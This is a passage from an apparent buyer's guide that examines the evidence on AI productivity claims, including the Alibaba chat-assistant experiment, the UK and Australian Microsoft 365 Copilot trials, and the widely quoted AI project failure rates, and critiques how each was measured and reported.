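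The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5 scores about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding benchmark, so the result is a useful warning against treating a benchmark score as a gain in output. It is weaker evidence that the better model made no difference. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so the share had little room to rise, and in a sample Hua examined, 95% of the requests were merged by the developers who wrote them. The figures also would not show whether developers used the stronger model to attempt harder jobs. Hua did not compare using AI with not using it, which is the comparison a first-time buyer wants.

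*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026) may provide better evidence. It is a registered plan to test how different levels of AI access affect developers with different kinds of expertise. The AI models will also attempt every task alone, which should show how much the human adds.

### Customer service at Alibaba

Customer service is closer to what many small firms do, and it has a clearer measure of success because customers with unsolved problems tend to come back. In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen staff out of 5,940 recent hires who answer customers by text chat. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and staff could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

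*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that over four weeks an AI assistant for customer service staff cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose slightly, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The assistant did not change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The researchers attribute these results to the assistant making conversations smoother without giving staff new powers to issue a refund or bend a rule.

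The percentages are accurate, but a vendor could use "7.9% faster" to make a small saving sound large. Identifying a problem took about 36 seconds on average, so the saving was roughly three seconds. The whole chat, which lasted nearly eight minutes, was about five seconds shorter. These averages include the many chats in which staff didn't use the assistant. Five seconds per chat would add up to more than 500 hours of work a day at Alibaba, which receives some 400,000 requests daily, but only about three minutes a day at a shop that answers 40 chats.

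The benefits were also uneven. Ni and colleagues sorted staff into fifths by the ratings customers had given them before the experiment. The assistant shortened chats by 5.7% for the lowest-rated fifth and raised their ratings by 0.81 points. For the highest-rated fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. These staff handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer in other chats while customers waited.

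The reported effects on ratings may be exaggerated. Staff with unusually bad ratings one month tend to get better ones the next, with or without AI, and unusually good ratings tend to fall. Among the lowest-rated staff who had the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80 points between the two months, almost exactly the effect the researchers attribute to it. Either similar staff without the assistant hardly improved, which would be surprising, or the researchers counted some of this natural rebound as a benefit.

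Other research also finds that novices gain more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an assistant made customer-support staff 14–15% more productive on average and novices 34% more productive. The company introduced the tool in stages rather than purely at random, and its staff dealt with longer technical problems, which may leave more time to save. Because gains can vary with experience, a manager who tests a product only on the best employees could underestimate it, while testing it only on new recruits could lead the manager to expect too much from everyone else.

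### Costs, later effects and output

A randomised experiment measures the difference between two groups, so the result leaves out anything that affects both equally. If a firm's technical staff spend a month setting up a product and checking who can see which files, the measured saving stays the same because that work affects workers with and without licences equally. The result also leaves out the product's price. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that coding agents can cost a large company millions of dollars a year, and a gain in pull requests doesn't show whether the extra code was worth it.

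Most experiments are also short. Microsoft's lasted about six months and Alibaba's four weeks. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff the day after its experiment ended, which left no control group for measuring later effects. The effects could improve over time as people learn what a tool is good for, or worsen if they stop learning the job.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well and had little advantage when they later had to extend it without the agent. The students used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and workers who will always have an agent available may not face the same difficulty.

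Borg (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. In an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, some wrote a new feature with AI and some without. Other developers then changed the code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the feature had been written with AI. The project was small, however, and a firm may still want someone on its staff who understands the code.

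Licence holders in Microsoft's experiment spent less time on email but didn't finish significantly more documents, and the logs don't show what they did with the time they saved. At the $38 an hour that Forrester used in its ROI study, the 12 minutes a week saved on reading email are worth about $34 a month per licence, while the 1.3 hours a week cut from email sessions are worth about $212. If half of that time turns into useful work, as Forrester assumes, the values fall to $17 and $106. On email alone, Copilot is therefore worth less than its $30 subscription by the first measure of email time, and slightly more than its full monthly cost of $91 by the second.

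## Buyers' own trials: Microsoft 365 Copilot in government

A buyer that runs its own trial has no product to sell and can choose the staff, the tasks and the questions. Public bodies in Britain and Australia tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 and early 2025 and published detailed results. Their estimates of the time it saved range from about 10 minutes to an hour a day. Much of that gap comes from how each body calculated its estimate, since they all tested versions of the same product and two of the British departments also took part in the largest trial.

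### Asking users how much time they saved

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads technology projects across the British government, organised a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot for 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies between 30 September and 31 December 2024. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, published in June 2025, reports that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

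The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range for the average time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes. Capping the top range was cautious, because someone who saved two hours counted as saving one. But nobody timed any work, and users had to guess how long their day would have taken without Copilot. The programmers in METR's first experiment made the same kind of guess and believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

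The people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month. If the 12,885 people who didn't answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average saving for all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes.

GDS had no comparison group, so it couldn't check users' estimates of the time they saved against the working days of similar staff without Copilot. It also couldn't establish how users spent that time. The survey is better evidence of what users thought of Copilot, and 82% of them didn't want to go back to working without it.

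### Adding a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, gave Copilot licences to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares survey answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. Both groups estimated how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This improves on the GDS method because the estimates for work without Copilot come from colleagues who don't have it, so users don't have to imagine a day without it.

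But the two groups weren't alike. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served, and the licence holders were much more interested in AI than the other group. DWP tried to correct for this with regression, a statistical method that in effect compares people who are similar in other recorded ways. Without any correction, the estimated saving was 10 minutes. Adjusting for department, grade, gender, age, job and health raised it only to 11. When DWP also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes, which it published as its main result.

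An adjustment can raise an estimate this way if keen staff normally spend longer on the tasks. Suppose keen staff spend 50 minutes a day on email and other staff spend 40, and Copilot cuts the keen users' time to 31. The users seem to save 9 minutes a day when compared with colleagues who aren't keen, but they save 19 when compared with keen colleagues who have no licence.

DWP thinks something like this happened. It had chosen its adjustments before collecting the data, so it didn't simply pick the highest number. But it asked users about their initial interest in Copilot only after they had used it for months. People who came to like the product may have remembered being keen from the start, and the regression would then have compared them with the wrong colleagues. DWP also had no record of how long the tasks took before the trial, so it couldn't check whether keen staff really did spend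 longer on them. The published margin of error, 17 to 22 minutes, allows for chance but not for these problems.

It is also unclear whether 19 minutes is a saving for the whole day. The number matches the average of DWP's eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe because only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour when DWP asked them directly. Another 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. The GDS method would turn those answers into an average of about 37 minutes. DWP's surveys can therefore produce figures of 10, 19, 37 or 155 minutes, depending on the calculation.

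All of these figures are based on self-reports. Users' licences were due to expire at the end of March, and 77% were "extremely interested" in an extension. DWP acknowledges that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced their answers.

### Counting wasted and extra work

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran a trial of 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relies mainly on diaries that staff kept for a week, with a response rate of 32%. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Some work done with an AI assistant is useless, and some would never have been done otherwise. DBT tried to allow for both by having staff also note whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task anyway.

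If the answer to either of the last two questions was no, DBT counted all the time spent with Copilot as a loss. The table shows how this would work for an imaginary employee.

| Task | Minutes without Copilot | Minutes with Copilot | What happened | Simple saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 60 | 20 | Used the summary | 40 | 40 |
| Make slides | 60 | 30 | Threw the slides away | 30 | −30 |
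| Make a picture for a newsletter | 45 | 15 | Would not otherwise have made one | 30 | −15 |
| Total | | | | 100 | −5 |

The employee could truthfully report that every task was faster with Copilot and that it saved 100 minutes, and still have five minutes less for other work than without Copilot.

In DBT's results, the adjustment reduced the average saving on drafting documents only slightly, from 1.5 hours per task to 1.3. The saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 0.8 hours to zero for making presentations. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. Scheduling had the largest loss, at 0.6 hours, but staff recorded only 14 cases of it.

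DBT doesn't give a total saving per day, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it, then dividing by 300 diaries and five working days, gives about 56 minutes a day before the adjustment and 24 after it. The adjusted figure is close to the GDS figure, though it too covers only people who chose to fill in a diary.

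The adjustment is a little harsh, since it treats every extra task as worthless. A picture for a newsletter may not be worth 15 minutes, but an analysis that nobody had time for before might be worth several hours. Still, it would be wrong to count such a task as time saved, because nobody would have done it without Copilot. A buyer could ask staff what the extra work was for and judge its value separately.

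DBT also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst score the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With only two or three people in each group, one skilled or unskilled person could have changed any of these results. DBT concludes that the sessions broadly supported the diaries, but this overstates the agreement, since the diaries had shown time saved on data analysis and Copilot users were slower in Excel.

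The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. To test this, DBT would have needed to measure what staff produced, such as the number of briefings they finished or letters they answered, and compare it with the output of similar staff without Copilot. DBT collected little data on productivity because measuring it wasn't a key aim. It did interview six colleagues without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement, but colleagues might easily miss a gain of 20 minutes a day. The result is therefore compatible with a useful gain in productivity or with none.

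The department gave about 30% of its licences to randomly selected staff. It could have run a small randomised experiment by putting the same questions to staff who were eligible for the draw but didn't get a licence. Instead, it used the random group to make the sample more representative, which worked only partly because 82% of the diaries came from volunteers.

### The Australian trials

Australia's government ran an earlier trial, from January to June 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) draws on interviews, focus groups and surveys, including one that 831 people answered after using the product. Participants volunteered for the trial and estimated their own time savings. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61% that it improved their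 work, while up to 7% said it added time to some activities.

The best-known result is a saving of an hour, but the agency describes it in two ways. It says in one place that participants estimated savings of "up to an hour" when summarising information, writing a first draft or searching, and in another that the saving was "around an hour a day" for these tasks. It is unclear whether someone who did all three would save one hour or three. Only a third of participants used Copilot daily, so the typical licence holder's saving can't be an hour a day.

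The Australian Treasury joined the trial late and evaluated its own 218 participants over 14 weeks from May to August 2024. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) includes a pre-trial survey, which the British evaluations lacked. Among the 100 people surveyed both before and after the trial, 85% had expected Copilot to make them faster and 49% said it had. One official reported that comparing suppliers' quotes, which normally took six or seven hours, took less than an hour with Copilot, including the time spent checking its work.

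The Treasury also asked managers, who had less reason to defend a tool they might not be using themselves. Of the 49 who replied, 80% saw no effect on the timeliness of their team's work and 59% saw none on its efficiency, but across government almost two-thirds of managers reported a gain in efficiency and quality. Managers' reports are imperfect too, because a manager may not notice that someone finished the meeting notes 20 minutes early, especially if that person spent the time on another task.

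### How others retold the results

The trials' reports mostly state their limits, but other people often left these out when describing the findings. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* converts the 26 minutes into almost two weeks a year for each person, and says this is like giving 1,130 people a full year back. That total seems to come from multiplying 13 days by all 20,000 licence holders and dividing by a working year of 230 days. The same calculation for only the 7,115 people who answered the survey gives about 400. A note at the end discloses that the savings are self-reported, but describes them as averaged across all 20,000 licence holders.

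Microsoft quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day". His government was trying to save £45 billion through technology, so a buyer can have its own reasons to welcome a good result. Microsoft also quotes a DWP work coach "involved in the trial" who used Copilot to help a jobseeker's small business. Work coaches advise people in Jobcentres, but DWP's evaluation states that Jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot during its trial, and neither document explains the discrepancy.

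Microsoft later presented the GDS findings in a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, under the heading "Independent Evaluation". GDS is independent of Microsoft, but the heading may lead buyers to expect that someone measured the savings.

Headlines overstated the evidence both for and against Copilot. The headline of Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) gave DWP's 19-minute figure as plain fact. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) had "no productivity improvement" in its headline about DBT's trial, although the article correctly reported that the department had found no evidence of an improvement. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* was closer to the finding.

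In Australia, people drew almost opposite conclusions from one report. Puthucode, a Microsoft manager, wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* that it showed "significant productivity gains". iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* led with the finding that two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) turned the report's figure of an hour saved into a daily average for everyone. A non-expert buyer who read only one of these articles could easily become too optimistic or too pessimistic about Copilot.

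### How much of the saved time must be useful

Even a doubtful estimate can help a buyer if the product is cheap enough. Over 220 working days, 19 minutes a day adds up to about 70 hours a year and 26 minutes to about 95. At $30 a month, the price in Forrester's 2025 study of Copilot, a licence costs $360 a year. At that study's wage of $38 an hour, this buys about 9.5 hours of work:

$360 ÷ $38 = 9.5 hours

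To cover the cost of the licence, staff must turn 9.5 hours into useful work, or about 13 minutes a week. That is 14% of the 70 hours, or 10% of the 95 hours based on the GDS figure. The Australian Treasury reached the same weekly figure for a mid-level official, using its own pay and licence costs.

The licence could pay for itself even if users overstated a 19-minute saving fivefold. The true saving would then be about 14 hours a year, and 68% of that time would have to become useful work. The case for giving Copilot to someone who uses it daily is therefore fairly strong, even though nobody knows exactly how much time it saves.

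The share of saved time that must become useful work rises when many people leave their licences unused. On an average working day, about 30% of DBT's licence holders used Copilot. The table shows the required share if only some licence holders save 19 or 26 minutes a day and the rest save nothing. The last row uses the 9% weekly usage rate at the least active firm in Microsoft's randomised experiment.

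| Licence holders who save time | Share needed at 19 minutes a day | Share needed at 26 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 10% |
| 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 9% | 151% | 110% |

A share above 100% means the licences can't pay for themselves even if staff put every saved minute to good use. Using the full monthly cost of $91 from Forrester's study instead of the licence price would roughly triple every figure in the table.

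A buyer should use its own price and wages in the calculation, and can get the rate of use from the product's dashboard. It can then move unused licences to people who want them, which may improve the return more than estimating the minutes saved more precisely. Dashboard data can also help check the estimated time saving. DBT's licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes for them to save 26 minutes a day. That is plausible for the notes of a long meeting but not for a short email.

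### Newer trials and newer versions

These trials tested the Copilot of 2024 and early 2025, and Microsoft has kept changing it. Excel was one of the programs where Copilot performed worst in the British and Australian trials, and Microsoft (2026) was still adding Excel features in the week ending 3 November 2026. A few employees could repeat DBT's Excel task in an afternoon to see whether the current version does better.

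The largest later trial was in England's National Health Service (NHS). According to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, 30,000 people took part and reported saving 43 minutes a day. Constantin also reports that the NHS announced in June 2026 that it would give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools*, lists the promised benefits as better services, lower costs and "more time for care".

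The 43 minutes is about two-thirds higher than the 26 that GDS reported, but the difference doesn't measure how much Copilot improved, because health workers do different jobs from civil servants and DWP staff's answers already implied a saving of 37 minutes with the early 2025 version. Since half a million people can't all start on the same day, the NHS could choose at random which teams get Copilot first and compare their waiting times, paperwork and overtime with those of teams that don't have it yet.

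## Surveys and forecasts of AI project failure

The government trials tested one product in a few organisations. A buyer who wants to know how AI purchases turn out in general will soon read that 80%, 85% or 95% of AI projects fail. Most of these figures rest on weaker evidence than the vendors' advertised figures already discussed.

### "85% of AI projects fail"

The 85% figure started as a forecast about errors. In February 2018, Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. Gartner didn't ask anyone whether a project had failed, and few people could have answered, because only 4% of chief information officers in a survey cited in the same press release had put AI into use.

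Gartner did not define "erroneous outcomes" or explain how it arrived at 85%. An invoice reader that misreads one invoice in a hundred delivers some erroneous outcomes but may still be well worth its price. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that the popular version misreads Gartner's sentence, but says it is hard to be certain where the statistic came from.

When Gartner surveyed companies about real projects, the results were far better than an 85% failure rate. Gartner (2018) surveyed 307 online-commerce organisations that were using or piloting AI, and about 70% called their projects very or extremely successful. Gartner (2022) surveyed 699 people in the United States, Germany and Britain in late 2021 and found that 54% of AI projects, on average, went from pilot to regular use, compared with 53% in its 2019 survey. These surveys also have weaknesses, since people may overrate their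 own projects and a project can reach regular use and still lose money.

### "Over 80% fail"

A 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research institute, repeated the claim that over 80% of AI projects fail. The report was based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail, but the figure came from other research that RAND cited. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* attributed the figure correctly, while Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented it as RAND's own result.

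The two articles also differ on the failure rate and what they compare it with. ITPro wrote that "as many as" 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. Tom's Hardware wrote that "over 80%" fail, twice the rate of technology start-ups that don't use AI. A project failing is different from a company failing, so at least one of these comparisons must be wrong.

Similar figures circulated before RAND's report. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed*, mentions recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate at between 83% and 92%. He doesn't name the surveys, so readers can't find out who answered them or what counted as failure. The article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises not to charge customers who see no benefit within 30 days. Sengupta may be right that many projects lose money,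 but a high reported failure rate also helps to sell a product with a guarantee.

### "95% of pilots fail"

The most famous figure comes from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025. The table shows how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

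| Stage | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into it | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put it into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure is the share of organisations without a successful task-specific tool, and most of those had never tried one. Out of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, a success rate of 25% among those that ran one. The same calculation for general chatbots gives 80%. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report in detail, blames both journalists and the researchers for the confusion. Challapally and colleagues wrote in one place that 95% of *organisations* were getting no return, in another that 5% of *pilots* were "extracting millions in value", and in a third that enterprise AI had a 95% failure rate.

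The researchers also define success in two different ways. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot with measurable results, and the researchers write that they measured returns six months after the pilot. A project could therefore be going well and still not count. Wiblin calls this an extremely high bar and concludes that a quarter of custom AI tools quickly make a profit. This conclusion goes too far, because a productivity gain would count even without a profit, and an executive's remark could be enough to establish it.

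The sample is also too small to support either reading. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations, as seems likely, 5% is about three of them, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. About ten organisations would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%. Wiblin's "a quarter" describes the data better than "5%", but it is hardly more reliable as an estimate for other companies.

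News coverage made the study look bigger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and described the successful 5% as achieving rapid revenue growth, a narrower definition of success than either one in the report. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) gave the correct numbers the next day. By then the story was spreading, and *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) links it to a fall in technology shares that week. Kahn points out that earlier figures had not caused the same alarm. The consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached regular use, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

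Challapally and colleagues had a stake in their conclusion. They argue that most AI tools disappoint because the tools don't remember or learn from feedback. They recommend agents that do, and name NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling this kind of technology. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results. Their explanation may be correct: a corporate lawyer told them that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but repeated the same mistakes because it didn't learn from her edits.

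In the same report, tools developed with an outside vendor reached full use about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Kahn writes that in-house projects succeeded "one-third as often", but the correct figure is about half as often. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair because companies that buy may differ from companies that build. If at least a third of both kinds of project reached full use, the overall rate can't be 5%, or even 25%, unless the researchers were counting something different. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of both the 95% quoted by critics and the 67% that a vendor could quote.

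The results are also old. The study closed in June 2025, so any project it measured six months after its pilot must have finished that pilot by the end of 2024. That project would have used far weaker models than a product on sale in December 2026.

### Gartner on AI agents

In a June 2025 press release, Gartner forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 and estimated that about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are real. The release also reports a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, and readers could mistake all three for the results of one study. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested cautiously, 8% had invested nothing, and 31% were waiting or unsure.

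Only the poll has a stated source. It covered spending, so it does not support the other two numbers, which concern cancelled projects and vendors' products. It is also a weak guide to spending, because its respondents were webinar attendees, who may be more interested in the subject than most managers, and several may work for the same company.

Gartner doesn't disclose how many projects it examined for the forecast or what it would count as a cancellation. It also doesn't name the 130 vendors in its estimate or give the criteria they met. Its paying clients may get more detail, but without it a buyer can't tell whether a particular vendor is one of the 130, so the estimate is of little use. Cyprus Mail reported both the forecast and the estimate without mentioning that Gartner hadn't published a method for either.

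The definition of an agent can greatly change the result. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees in May and June 2025. Only 15% were considering, piloting or using *fully autonomous* agents, which work without human oversight. In the webinar poll, 61% had put at least some money into agents of any kind. Anyone who checks the 40% forecast in 2028 will first have to decide which of these projects to count.

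If the forecast comes true and a little over 40% of agent projects are cancelled, that may be about normal for AI projects. In Gartner's 2021 survey, 46% of ordinary AI projects did not get from pilot to regular use, though some of those may have been delayed rather than cancelled.

Gartner (2026) gave a more useful warning in May 2026 about supply chain planning software, which decides what to order, make and ship. It explains that a fully autonomous product would have to draw up plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most products could not do this, and Gartner says any vendor promising it before 2027 is overstating what is possible. Gartner found that most "agent" features let users ask questions in plain language or offered recommendations, without changing how companies made decisions.

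Gartner doesn't name the products it looked at, but a buyer can use its definition in a demonstration by asking the vendor to show each step and point out where a person has to approve something. Gartner also recommends some uses where mistakes do little harm, such as forecasting demand for products with steady sales. AI is improving so quickly that Gartner's judgement of what vendors can deliver may not hold far beyond the date it gave.

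### Surveys in 2026

Recent surveys show that AI is widely used, but many companies can't yet see financial results from it. In August, the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit. That share had not grown since its previous survey.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026, at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. It found that 22% had successfully scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. Gartner calls this a "lack of success", but a company may have good reasons to use AI in only one department, such as a law firm that needs help searching documents but not with its accounts. In Gartner's 2021 survey, a third of organisations were applying AI across several business units. Use is very unlikely to have fallen since then. The earlier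 survey included only organisations that had deployed AI or planned to, and the newer question added the word "successfully".

The same survey found that "high performers" got a positive return from 81% of their AI projects. This may reflect good management, but leaving out dropped projects would also raise the rate. Gartner defines high performers partly as companies that regularly drop projects that do badly, and it doesn't say whether the 81% includes those projects. If five of a company's ten projects pay off and it drops four of the others, the success rate among its remaining projects is 83%, up from 50%, even though no project has improved.

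Gartner (2026) got a more detailed picture by asking 782 IT managers about individual projects in November and December 2025. They reported that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and the remaining 52% fell in between. A journalist could truthfully write that 72% of these projects fell short or that 80% avoided failure, and the two headlines would give readers opposite impressions.

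How long a project lasts is another possible measure of success. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of leaders at organisations with the most developed AI practices kept projects running for at least three years, compared with 20% at those with the least developed. Gartner published this in June 2025, and any project that had already lasted three years began before ChatGPT's release, so the result can't show how long companies will keep the generative AI products they have bought since.

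Most of these surveys cover fairly large organisations. The US Census Bureau, which does not sell AI advice, also surveys small ones. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), the Bureau's figures show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The Bureau's working paper put the national figure at 18% the previous winter. These figures measure use, so they include companies that are disappointed with AI and companies that have only just started using it.

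*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The sample is much larger and more carefully drawn than NANDA's, so it is better evidence that most firms had not noticed a large effect. But executives may miss a small effect, and for much of the three years before the survey, AI products were far less capable than they are now.

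### Failed projects and oversold products

A project can fail even if everything the vendor claimed is true. The product may need five years of clean sales records but the customer has only two, or the manager who wanted it may leave. Among managers in Gartner's survey about computer systems who had seen projects fail, 38% blamed a continuing lack of skills, and 38% said poor or missing data was a direct cause.

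Many managers also said they had expected too much too soon, such as AI immediately automating complex tasks or cutting costs. The product was oversold if a salesperson promised quick savings, but not if the managers got those expectations from news coverage, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two. Failures were most common in software meant to repair computer systems by itself and in agents managing work across several systems, where vendors have the most reason to exaggerate how independently their products work.

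Sharma, in *85 Percent of Data & AI Projects Fail!*, argues that pilots are meant to "kill bad ideas early", so a high failure rate can be a sign that they are working. This is right if the pilots are cheap and quick. Ten pilots at $5,000 each cost $50,000, and one success that saves $100,000 a year would more than cover that. The argument is a weak defense of a company that spends $2 million on a single project before finding out that the idea was bad.

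A project's success is equally weak evidence that the vendor's claims were true. If an advertisement promises a 40% time saving and the product delivers 10%, the customer may still keep it because the time saved is worth more than the subscription. That project would count as a success in a survey, even though the claim was false. To find out whether vendors exaggerate, researchers would have to record what each vendor promised before the purchase and compare it with what the customer got. None of the surveys behind the famous figures did this.

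### Saved time and unchanged profit

A product can save a lot of time and still have "no effect on profit." Suppose 50 employees each save 20 minutes a day over 220 working days, or about 3,670 hours a year in total. If half of that time turns into useful work, it is worth about $70,000 at the $38 an hour used in Forrester's Copilot study. Licences at $30 per employee per month cost $18,000 a year, so the firm is about $52,000 better off on paper.

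If the firm's annual profit is around $800,000 and normally moves up or down by $200,000, nobody could spot this gain in the accounts. Profit may not rise at all, because the firm pays the same salaries as before and employees may use the time saved to answer customers more carefully or go home on time. A competitor with the same software may also cut its prices, and the firm would then have to do the same, so its customers would get the benefit.

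A purchasing executive at a large drug company asked Challapally and colleagues how to justify a tool that makes a team faster when it "won't directly move revenue or decrease measurable costs". Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) similarly reports a Gartner analyst's view that companies find it hard to connect spending on productivity with a financial benefit.

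Some savings do appear in company accounts. The clearest that Challapally and colleagues describe came from spending less on outside firms, including saving $2 million to $10 million a year on contractors who had handled customer service and documents.

A company with unchanged profit may be saving time, but its profit would also be unchanged if the product did nothing, so finding out requires measuring the work itself. A vendor that promised higher profit also can't defend that claim by pointing to saved hours.

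### Who publishes failure rates

Firms that publish alarming failure rates often sell help avoiding failure. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* reports that, by the end of the previous year, companies had abandoned at least half of generative AI projects after an early trial. It then invites readers to "talk to us" about how to avoid the causes. In 2024, Gartner forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% by the end of 2025. Gartner writes that it analysed hundreds of projects to identify the causes, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the share abandoned.

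Sweeney, whose firm advises small and mid-sized companies on new technology, also cites Gartner's 22% as a measure of the gap between AI spending and results, but the figure measures how widely companies use AI. Her advice to agree on a baseline before launch and write down what would count as success is still good and doesn't depend on the statistic.

A number can be right even if its source has a commercial interest in it. Gartner also published the 54% and 70% figures, which are less alarming and much less well known. Vendors can use high failure rates too, by telling a nervous buyer that 95% of projects fail but that their product will succeed. The buyer can ask how many of the vendor's customers from two years ago are still paying, which the vendor can look up in its billing records.

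## Field studies of the work and cost a purchase leaves to the buyer

The customer's side of the work can take far longer than setting up the software, which is often ready in days, as a vendor may promise. In July 2023 the NHS in England launched a £21 million programme to put AI for reading chest scans into 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. It expected the networks to sign contracts by November and start using the software in December.

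Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The three networks they followed most closely signed their contracts in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the software.

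The delays occurred because losing bidders disputed decisions, some trusts insisted on signing their own contracts, each hospital had its own computer systems and approval rules, and staff were busy with patients. A firm of 50 people would avoid some of these delays because it has no losing bidders to answer and one person can sign the contract, but it would still have to do most of the other work.

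### Choosing a problem

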